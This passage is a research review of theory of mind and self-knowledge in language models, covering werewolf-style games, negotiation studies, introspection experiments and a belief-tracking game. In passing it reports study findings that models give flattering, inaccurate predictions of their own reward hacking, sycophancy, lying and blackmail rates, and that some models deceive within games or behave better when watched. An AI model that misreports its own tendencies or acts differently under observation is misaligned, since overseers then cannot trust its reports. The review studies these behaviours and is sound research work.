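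The scoring may exaggerate the players' errors. A player counted as suspicious only if it named the other as a mafia member with at least 50% confidence. In the opening round, 91.6% of role guesses were "unknown", so vague distrust went unrecorded even if its target had noticed it. The reports could also be unstable, which would make them hard for other players to predict reliably. When Karpov and colleagues repeated a question from the same point in a game, the answers named different top suspects in 42 of 90 comparisons. The disagreements all came from introductions and night phases, not from the discussion or votes they checked.

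*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether players can act on how others see them. It added a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote to exile it, so the Jester has to make the villagers falsely believe it is a werewolf. The real werewolves should recognise the Jester and keep it in the game. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%.

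The Jester's wins are poor evidence that it knew what the villagers believed, because it could win by always acting suspiciously. They depend as much on other players' mistakes. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted to exile the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, which helped the Jester win. Some advice that models wrote for themselves between games is more revealing. DeepSeek-V3.1 noted that the Jester should make itself look like a werewolf by deflecting attention from the main suspect, but only once that suspect was out of the game, to avoid seeming to be on the villagers' side. This advice takes other players' views of the Jester into account, although a model could have picked it up from human discussions of the game.

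Other tests of behaviour are open to similar objections. *SODE* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learns either that future opponents will see whether it cooperated or that its choice is anonymous. An agent that cooperates more in public could be concerned about what others will think, or could only be following a rule to behave well when watched. Strategic lying, which is part of Ackerman's game, can likewise be a learned habit unless the best lie depends on what the opponent believes.

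### Negotiators who predict their partner's belief

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, measured how accurately models predict a partner's belief. They had models from two families negotiate in pairs over five issues in a job offer or a supply contract. Each side had a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it, so its top priority was hidden from the partner. After each of the 160 negotiations, the researchers gave a model the transcript and one side's table. They asked it what the partner's top priority was and, separately, what the partner believed that side's top priority was.

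The answers identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Predictions of the partner's belief matched what the partner had reported 72.5% of the time. Li and colleagues write that an agent remains accurate about its partner's belief "precisely when that belief is wrong". The 72.5% doesn't show this, because a negotiator that assumes its partner has correctly identified its priority will be right whenever the partner is. The predictions matched the negotiator's true priority almost as often, 68.8% of the time, and the difference isn't significant.

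Together, the three percentages limit how accurate the predictions can have been when the partner was wrong. Each negotiation had two sides, so there were 320 predictions. The partner's belief was right in 164 cases and wrong in 156. The predictions matched the partner's belief 232 times and the true priority 220 times, for a total of 452 matches. When the partner was wrong, a prediction could match at most one of them, so these cases account for at most 156 matches. At least 296 matches must therefore come from the cases where the partner was right. Each correct prediction in those cases matches both the belief and the true priority and counts twice, so at least 148 of the 164 were correct.

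| | Partner's belief was right | Partner's belief was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction matched the partner's belief | 90–100% | 44–54% |
| Prediction matched the negotiator's true priority | 90–100% (the same answers) | 36–46% |

The predictions were therefore almost always correct when the partner's belief was true, but only about half the time when it was false. Half is well above the 20% expected from guessing, so the model wasn't always assuming that the partner had read it correctly. But in many of the false-belief cases it got wrong, the model named the true priority, as if the partner could see the private table.

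Even the successes with false beliefs may not reflect reasoning about the partner. A single model answered all the questions for both sides, from the same transcript. If it misread a remark as a sign of what a negotiator wanted most, it could make the same mistake both when answering as the partner and when predicting the partner's answer. The two answers would match, although the model had only repeated its own reading. For at least half of the negotiators, the "you" in the questions also referred to a part that a different model had played.

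The model's own stake also influenced its answers. Li and colleagues cast it as an outside reader of the same transcripts and gave it points of its own. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its points matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% when they were reversed. It seems to have partly treated its own priorities as the negotiator's.

A different model could answer for the partner, which would remove the risk of one model agreeing with itself. The researchers could also give the partner a false tip about the negotiator's priorities before the talks and let the negotiator see it. They could then check whether the negotiator's prediction followed its real priorities or the tip.

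## Whether models predict their own behaviour better than others can

A chatbot that says it would apologise after a complaint is probably right. It may know something about itself, or it may only know that chatbots often apologise. Researchers try to tell these apart by having model A predict its own behaviour and model B predict A's behaviour from the same evidence. If A does better, it may have privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an everyday example, since you know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while anyone else has to look for signs.

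An experiment on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, shows why the second predictor matters. Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low, and they counted a correct answer as a simple form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four GPT and Gemini models for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and none did better than chance. Even a correct answer would have rested on evidence in the sentence that any other model could use too.

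### Predicting one letter of an answer

The comparison between A and B comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). The researchers asked models about answers the models had not yet given. A model might see the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of its continuation. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". It might also have to predict whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself by ignoring the question and just completing the phrase. They allowed no written reasoning, and checked each prediction by running the model on the original prompt.

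Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six sets of prompts, and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 26.4% to 48.5%. To check how much of this came from the examples alone, they also trained each model on the same number of examples of the other's behaviour:

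| Behaviour of | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicts itself better than the other predicts it, so the gap can't come from one being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a shortage of examples isn't the reason either. GPT-3.5, however, predicted itself only 0.8 points better than other models predicted it.

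Training also improved the models' predictions of how their answers vary. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On questions like this, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual percentages fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, even though the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Training to predict another model reduced the gap only to 21.3.

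Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about the model's own behaviour, and it also changed how the model answered other prompts. On those prompts, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The difference was large for questions about the ethical stance of its answer (76.0% against 24.0%, where guessing would give 50%) and small for questions about the answer's third character (24.9% against 18.3%). A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

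The researchers suspect that the models simulate themselves, meaning that a model internally works out what it would write and then identifies the second letter. This is a modest kind of privileged access, because the model only has to run its usual computation and use the result. It doesn't need any idea of itself as one assistant among many.

Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The trained models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, which depends on a long output that a single pass can't produce. They also couldn't tell whether their own answers were biased towards an opinion. The training didn't consistently help on broader tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model have to coordinate with each other. The coordination test is the closest of these to second-order theory of mind, since each copy has to consider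 what the other will expect it to do.

### The problem of the near-twin

Model A is always more similar to itself than model B is to it, so A may predict its own behaviour better than B does because its preferences are a better guide to the answer. Similarly, if a woman is asked which city her twin sister would name, she can say the first one she thinks of and will often be right, without any access to her sister's mind.

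Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models of between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. They took pairs of almost identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared the probabilities that the model gave them:

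Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers to get a second score, Δmeta. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its Δmeta should match its own Δdirect better than it matches the Δdirect of a nearly identical model.

Each model's score on one measure matched a very similar model's score on the other about as well as it matched its own. After the researchers accounted for how similar each pair of models was, the match within a single model was, if anything, weaker than expected. The correlation between a model's own two scores was low, never above 0.25, although the models usually favoured the grammatical sentence on both measures. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and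 random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make the models agree.

Song and colleagues point out that the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o had no such control. This is a fair objection, even though each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, because each model is also more similar to itself than to the other. But their grammar results don't refute the earlier ones, because their models weren't trained in self-prediction, and GPT-4o and Llama had also failed without that training.

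Near-twins also make self-knowledge hard to detect. If two models behave almost identically, even a model that has perfect access to itself, or simulates itself accurately, will predict its twin almost as well as it predicts itself. Repeating the 2024 training with near-twins, and scoring only the prompts where their answers differ, would avoid this problem.

### Introspect-Bench and other tests from 2026

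Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage without any training. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has 796 questions in four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word of its answer before writing the answer |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict how likely it is to choose each option after reasoning step by step |
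| Prompt reconstruction | Read one of its answers and pick the wording of the question that produced it |
| Heads-up | Write ten clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess |

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The researchers tried to rule out answers that any model would give. For example, they wrote 750 dilemmas and kept only the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. This makes it hard to succeed by knowing what AI systems usually choose, but a model could still succeed because it resembles the one it is predicting. In the heads-up task, a copy of the model shares all the associations of the model that wrote the clues, so the clues will suit it even if the writer did not take the reader into account. The task is also too easy to separate models, since all scored above 90%.

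The dilemma task looks more promising because the model has to predict a choice it makes after long reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. But the prompt also included an instruction to focus on "your specific biases and tendencies as an AI model", and telling a model to imagine careful reasoning may be enough to make any answer more balanced. Naphade and colleagues did not ask GPT-5.2 how another AI system would choose after the same reasoning.

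They also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers with arbitrary words, and found that it could then predict those words when asked what its first word would be. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can pass by ignoring the question about itself and just answering the prompt. Questions about the second letter were meant to block this shortcut.

Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the best scores for word prediction (60.4%) and dilemmas (70.3%) but got only 42.2% on prompt reconstruction, where Grok 4.1 Fast led with 60.7%. Across the ten models in the score table, word prediction and dilemmas correlate at about 0.56, but this falls to about 0.26 without the weakest model, Hermes 4, so ten models are too few to say how weak the connection is. The table also has a row called "Self Introspection" whose meaning is unclear, and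 five of the ten models have a higher average than that row. The correlation between theory of mind and "self-knowledge" may depend on which of these tasks researchers use.

Two other studies from 2026 disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers, then measured how much each explanation helped an outside model predict what the original model would do next. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce hidden reasoning to consult. But the other explainers came from different model families, so similarity could again explain some of the advantage.

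*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. Training a model on its own behaviour improved its predictions, but a different model trained on the same data predicted that behaviour just as well. Both models are small, and privileged access may be easier to find in larger ones, as GPT-3.5's tiny advantage suggests.

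### "You" and "capable AI agents in general"

Most of these tests are about single answers, but developers usually want to know about tendencies, such as how often a model will give in to a user who is wrong. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know their own tendencies on nine evaluations. Seven cover demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, reward hacking (earning more points by picking an answer the model believes is wrong), misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two use conversations in which the model works for an airline, and measure how often it breaks the airline's rules and how often it passes a customer on to a human.

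The twelve entries cover nine models. Six are small or mid-sized, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each appear once with reasoning and once without.

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law or physics, and a user then insists that another option is correct. The researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject. They also ask it to predict the rate, for example with "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you change your answer?" The score is the correlation between predicted and actual rates across subjects. A model that predicts 0% for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't show which subjects it is more likely to give in on.

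The key comparison is the generic-subject control, which asks the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". These are the average correlations with the model's actual behaviour:

| What the predictor sees | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
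| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody; the average is the prediction | +0.53 |

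Predictions improve when models get more information, but not when the question asks about "you". With the exact questions, the generic version does slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Other models' answers about themselves predict a model's behaviour better still. Part of their lead may come from averaging, which cancels out the random errors of individual models, so Blandfort and Pawar also compared one model at a time. A model's predictions about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had fixed their main claims before seeing the final data. In earlier data, models had seemed to have a clear self-advantage on misuse and factual knowledge, but it vanished in the final test.

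A null result is weak evidence against self-knowledge when models behave alike. Models mostly find the same school subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in factual knowledge is specific to one model. For breaking the airline's rules, about 97% is, so any special knowledge models have of themselves should show up there. On the two airline evaluations, questions about "you" predicted behaviour better than generic ones, with correlations of +0.11 versus −0.09 for breaking rules and +0.22 versus +0.02 for handing customers over. But other models' answers about themselves predicted it just as well (+0.24 and +0.21), so the advantage does not come from knowledge of one model in particular. Each correlation also rests on only seven situations, and the models saw only the start of a long conversation.

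The generic question's small lead comes from the evaluation of misuse under pressure, where it scored +0.43 and the question about "you" scored +0.06. In that evaluation, models asked about themselves often just denied that they would ever commit the misuse. Across the other eight evaluations, both questions average about +0.26. So the results support the claim that asking about "you" adds nothing, but give little reason to think that asking about AI agents in general is better for ranking situations.

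The published version of the generic question still described the situation with "you", so a model could have answered by imagining itself there and reporting what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also removed every "you" from the description, leaving only the test questions unchanged. The correlations for the six smaller models were +0.37 when the final question was about "you" and +0.38 when it was about AI assistants in general.

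This doesn't settle the matter, because a model might use its own reaction to a question as a guide to how any AI system would react. There was a hint of this in the earlier data on factual knowledge. When models predicted the scores of another, named model, their predictions fitted their own scores (+0.28) better than that model's (+0.21). If the effect is real, models project from themselves when they think about others. But it appeared on the same evaluation where models' advantage in predicting themselves later failed to replicate.

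### A flattering difference

Models consistently gave more favourable predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower. When they could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher than other agents.

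Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models tend to answer "Would you do this?" with a statement of policy ("I would not"), but answer a question about a hundred agents with an estimate. In their wording tests, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when they changed only the subject of the question. They recommend the generic question when nobody can measure the behaviour directly.

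Their figures only partly support that advice. The generic question removes most of the average understatement, but its typical error is no smaller, at 27 points with only a description against 25 for the question about "you". On reward hacking, the models' estimates for themselves were on average 2 points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points too high, so the more flattering estimates were on average closer to the truth.

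Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation for plain self-report was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models, but the 95% interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, leaves room for a real improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to report on themselves more accurately (r = 0.48), but with so few models this could be chance. Giving the frontier models time to reason improved some of their predictions, both about themselves and about AI agents in general.

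### Training a model on its own record

Since the 2024 advantage appeared only after training, Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict themselves. They showed each model groups of yes-or-no questions and taught it how often it had answered yes. They then tested, on new topics, whether it could predict how much more readily it affirms something when affirming it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", a tendency that differs a good deal between models. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from −0.17 to +0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from +0.76 to +0.95 for Gemma 4 31B.

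The training also changed how the models answered, and Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama 3.3 70B partly did the same, but their table shows the opposite, with 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new. If those figures are right, Llama resembles the GPT-4o model whose predictions changed along with its answers.

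The models' learning generalised only to a limited extent. All four got better at describing their own demographic bias, by more than their behaviour becoming more typical would explain. But they showed no consistent gain when they saw the exact test questions. Training one of them on single answers, as in the 2024 experiments, improved its predictions of single answers but not its knowledge of its general tendencies.

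According to Blandfort and Pawar, a model computes its next answer in the same pass in which it predicts that answer, so training can connect the prediction to the computation. A tendency, such as the fraction of a thousand conversations in which the model would give in, is not contained in any single pass. This explains much of the conflict between the studies, but not all of it. When models saw the exact questions, they predicted their behaviour on one question at a time, where self-simulation should help. They still showed no advantage, probably because they had not been trained in self-prediction.

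### A stricter definition of introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. The report must also come from what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". In "second-order belief", by contrast, the subject is usually somebody else's mind. Their example of privileged access without introspection is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too high. Its reports are accurate and use information that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't represent its own state as a state.

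Singh and colleagues then checked three earlier results and found that two of them don't show even privileged access. In experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read short descriptions of good and bad acts, such as telling a baby that you love her or hate her. The experimenters sorted these by a pattern in the model's internal activity, and the model learned from examples to predict the category. But the pattern followed the moral content of the sentences, which anyone can read. When Singh and colleagues used an arbitrary pattern instead, the models did little better than always choosing the most common category. This doesn't prove that the models lack access, because an arbitrary pattern may be harder to learn from examples. But in a second version of the experiment, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the input did at least as well as the models, so success there isn't evidence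 of access either.

The other result is about conflicting beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false statement, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to predict how strongly they would internally favour the true answer. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was correct 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on something as simple as how common the two names are.

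The third experiment does involve something an outsider can't see. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the pattern for a concept directly to the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Singh and colleagues could not test those models, so they used open ones. They also added a condition in which they left the internal activity alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought, and couldn't distinguish injected concepts from prompted ones even when "text manipulation" was one of the options.

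Those two models may therefore have detected only that something was odd. The same could be true of Claude, but Lindsey also asked it to name the concept, and detecting oddness would not be enough for that. The new condition tests detection but not naming.

Singh and colleagues accept that the 2024 experiments are evidence of privileged access, since a rival model given the same input and examples did worse. But they deny that a model represents itself just by simulating its own answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, calls privileged access "possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions". The best evidence for it still comes from a trained model predicting a short property of its own answer, and even that evidence lacks a comparison with a nearly identical model.

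### A theory of AI systems applied to oneself

Models seem to describe their general tendencies as they would describe those of any AI assistant. Their self-reports resemble each other more than they resemble how the models actually behave. Among the smaller models, reports about demographic bias correlated at 0.74 with other models' reports but only 0.35 with the reporting model's own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar think models learn a common picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for working out how it differs from the rest.

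This would be a machine version of Carruthers's view that people interpret themselves as they interpret others. The stricter definition of introspection doesn't count against it, because Singh and colleagues explicitly exclude such interpretive self-knowledge from their critique. If Carruthers's view also holds for models, a model should have no special advantage when interpreting evidence about itself, and it doesn't seem to have one. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of past behaviour, the models predicted the rest of their own behaviour (+0.24) no better than that of other models (+0.25).

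Knowing oneself and knowing others can therefore be closely linked without any privileged access. But self-knowledge of this kind is accurate only to the extent that the model is typical. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to keep its position where most chatbots give in. If the chatbot relies on a general theory of how AI systems behave, it will wrongly predict that it gives in too. If it has access to its own tendencies, the training would change its answers to questions about "you" but not those about AI agents in general.

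A theory of AI systems is also not necessarily a theory of mind. Someone can know that chatbots give in more often on law than on arithmetic without attributing beliefs to them. None of the nine evaluations requires a model to work out what anyone believes in order to predict its own behaviour. The equal scores for "you" and for AI agents in general suggest that both predictions draw on the same knowledge, which could be general knowledge that improves with capability. To test whether the ability to track beliefs is related to self-prediction, researchers need a task in which a model must track its own knowledge and someone else's under the same rules, as in Ackerman's game.

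## A game that tests modelling of self and others together

Most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure whether a model can tell what someone believes, but not whether it can act on that knowledge. If a friend is waiting at the wrong station, for example, a model can pass by saying that she thinks it is the right one, without having to think of phoning her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the ability to answer such questions literal theory of mind, and the ability to behave accordingly functional theory of mind. Models are often much better at the first than the second.

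### Naming a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould (no), whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould (pay), and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable (yes). Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each question.

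| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The awareness scores are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The awareness question also mentions the fact that matters, whereas the model has to think of it when answering the behaviour question. When Gu and colleagues put GPT-4o's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. Asking it to think step by step raised the score only to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned about the danger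 of snakes and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

The judgement scores are harder to interpret because "reasonable" can mean either sensible given what Mary knew or a good idea given the mould. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, which is so far below chance that it may have consistently read the question the second way.

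*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* repeated the test on three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour (63.2% with a reminder). Adding a solved question from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught the model to consider what people know, both scores should have risen.

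In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o uses a consistent method to predict people's choices. In one set of prompts, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each prompt states which fruit he likes and what he thinks each container holds, and GPT-4o predicts which one he will open. In the other set, a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every fruit prompt has a film prompt with the same logic.

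In both sets, GPT-4o's predictions were closest to those of a simple model of a rational person who weighs beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions for the two sets correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. It also sometimes explained an action by a belief or desire that would have led it to predict the opposite action.

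The correlations may make GPT-4o look worse than it is. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so different predictions could be sensible. The rational model also chooses the box in 85% of the fruit prompts, so there is little variation to correlate. But neither point explains the inconsistency between predictions and explanations within a single set. Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, so their results are weak evidence about newer models.

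Newer models also have trouble when they must act, but the gap between how well they act and how well they answer questions depends on how researchers choose the tasks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed agents with private information and a limited number of messages in a simulated house. On the hard tasks, seven frontier models answered 45.0% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Single attempts, which are a fairer comparison, succeeded about 5% of the time. That is still a large gap, but the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that models had already failed. On the standard tasks, where it used somewhat fewer failed examples, the models averaged 18.7% on the tasks and 19.1% on the questions. Gemini-Pro was better at acting (39.2%) than at answering (27.5%).

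### Ask, Tell or Pass

Ackerman built a text game in which a model has to act on both what it knows and what others know. The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players start in a room with several containers that can each hold one object. Players in the room know everything that happens there, while those outside know only who enters and leaves.

At the end of each scenario, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of which container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can Ask any player what is in a container, Tell any player what is in one, or Pass. Asking and telling are private and each carries a half-point penalty, while passing carries none. Players are allowed to lie.

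In one self-knowledge scenario, you, B, C and D are in the room, and C puts an apple in the box. You leave, and some time passes. You will have to say what is in the box. You last saw an apple there, but the other three are still inside. Under the rules, the game won't describe moves they make while you are out, so you don't know what is in the box now. B does, and has every reason to tell you the truth, so the correct action is to Ask B. If you had stayed in the room, the correct action would be to Pass.

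In a teammate scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. While you watch, D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. When asked what is in the bag, B will say "apple" and earn nothing unless you step in, so the correct action is to Tell B that the bag contains a ball. Sending the message deducts half a point, but B's correct answer earns a full point.

Ackerman used 26 scenarios to build four main tasks:

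| Task | Who answers | When to Pass | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model | It stayed in the room | It left and others stayed: Ask B |
| Teammate's knowledge | B | B stayed in the room | B left and missed a change: Tell B |
| True or false belief | B, who has left | B's belief is still true | B's belief is now false: Tell B |
| Teammate or opponent | Anyone | An opponent answers (lying also counts as correct) | The model or B answers and lacks information: Ask or Tell B |

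A player who always passes, or always takes the other plausible action, scores 50% on each task.

The scoring of the self-knowledge task has a flaw. Let p be the probability that the apple is still in the box. These are the average points for each choice, assuming that B answers honestly:

Pass and say "apple": p

Ask B: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Asking is therefore the better choice only if p is below 0.5. A player who realises it doesn't know where the apple is, but thinks it has probably stayed where it was, should pass, but the game counts this as a failure of self-knowledge. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily. If the penalty for asking were a tenth of a point, asking would be better unless p was above 0.9. The teammate scenario doesn't have this problem, because the model has seen the swap and knows that B is wrong.

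One of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes follows this logic. It wrote that it couldn't be certain a brick was still in the bag, worked out that passing would earn more if nothing had changed, and passed.

### Scores with and without written reasoning

Ackerman gave the game to 28 models released since May 2024 and to ten people from online channels about AI alignment. The people did well on all four tasks, which suggests the rules are clear and the participants read the self-knowledge scenarios as intended. Ackerman doesn't treat the participants as representative, and ten people who each saw every scenario once can't provide a precise benchmark.

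Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance on self-knowledge, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones. Seven of the stronger models, which Ackerman later used in the control experiments, had these scores:

| Model | Self-knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
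| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 91.7% | 56.7% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60.0% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 54.0% |

Five models scored exactly 50.0% on self-knowledge, so they probably passed every time, whether or not they had left the room.

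Ackerman reports that recent models match people at modelling others and that models older than GPT-5 fail every task, but the table doesn't fit either claim very well. Only GPT-5.2-chat did well on tasks about true or false belief, and GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5, scored 90.0% on tasks about the teammate's knowledge.

A simple shortcut could explain much of this pattern. In the teammate's-knowledge task, B is in the room at the end whenever B knows the answer, and outside whenever B is wrong. A model that tells B the answer whenever B is outside would score 100% on this task without considering what B believes. It would score 50% on the true or false belief task, where B is always outside. Claude Opus 4.6 scores close to this, with 98.3% and 60.0%. Asking whenever you are outside would similarly score 100% on the self-knowledge task, but the models don't seem to use that shortcut.

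With written reasoning, even older models did well on the tasks about others, and the best recent models were nearly perfect on all four. Models improved most at holding back unnecessary messages. In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag while everyone is there, then B leaves. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 spent half a point to tell B about the orange. With reasoning, it wrote that B had seen the orange go in, and it sent no message.

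Written reasoning doesn't help this much on every test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than similar models without built-in reasoning. Limiting the length of their reasoning improved the reasoning models' scores, and the other models scored higher when asked to think step by step. A moderate amount of reasoning may therefore be best. Reasoning may also help more in the game than on a story question, because a player has to combine the events with the rules and the points.

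### More events and more changes of mind

To see what the models keep track of, Ackerman made the scenarios harder in two ways. Some had more events but no more changes in what the players knew or believed, while others had more of these changes. For example, someone might move an object while B is out, making B's belief about its location false, and then move it back, making the belief true again.

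Additional events had small and inconsistent effects on models without written reasoning, but additional changes lowered their scores on some of the tasks about others. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the models hold other players' beliefs in something like a limited working memory. The result fits that explanation, but the shortcut could also explain some of it. If the extra changes come from B leaving and returning, a model that only tracks who is in the room also has more to track.

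Models that wrote out their reasoning were also sensitive to changes in belief, except on the self-knowledge task. Ackerman cautiously suggests that they may solve that task without tracking their own state step by step. That seems plausible, since it is enough for a model to remember that it has left the room. Extra events did lower these models' scores, apparently because they created more chances for the models' reasoning to go wrong.

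Models also did worse on self-knowledge when their reasoning referred to player A as "you", as the prompt does, and better when it used "I". This held only up to a point, because the reasoning with the most uses of "I" often consisted of repeated claims to know the answer. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about "you", quoted the rule that the game doesn't describe moves to absent players, and then concluded that nothing had moved because the game hadn't described anything.

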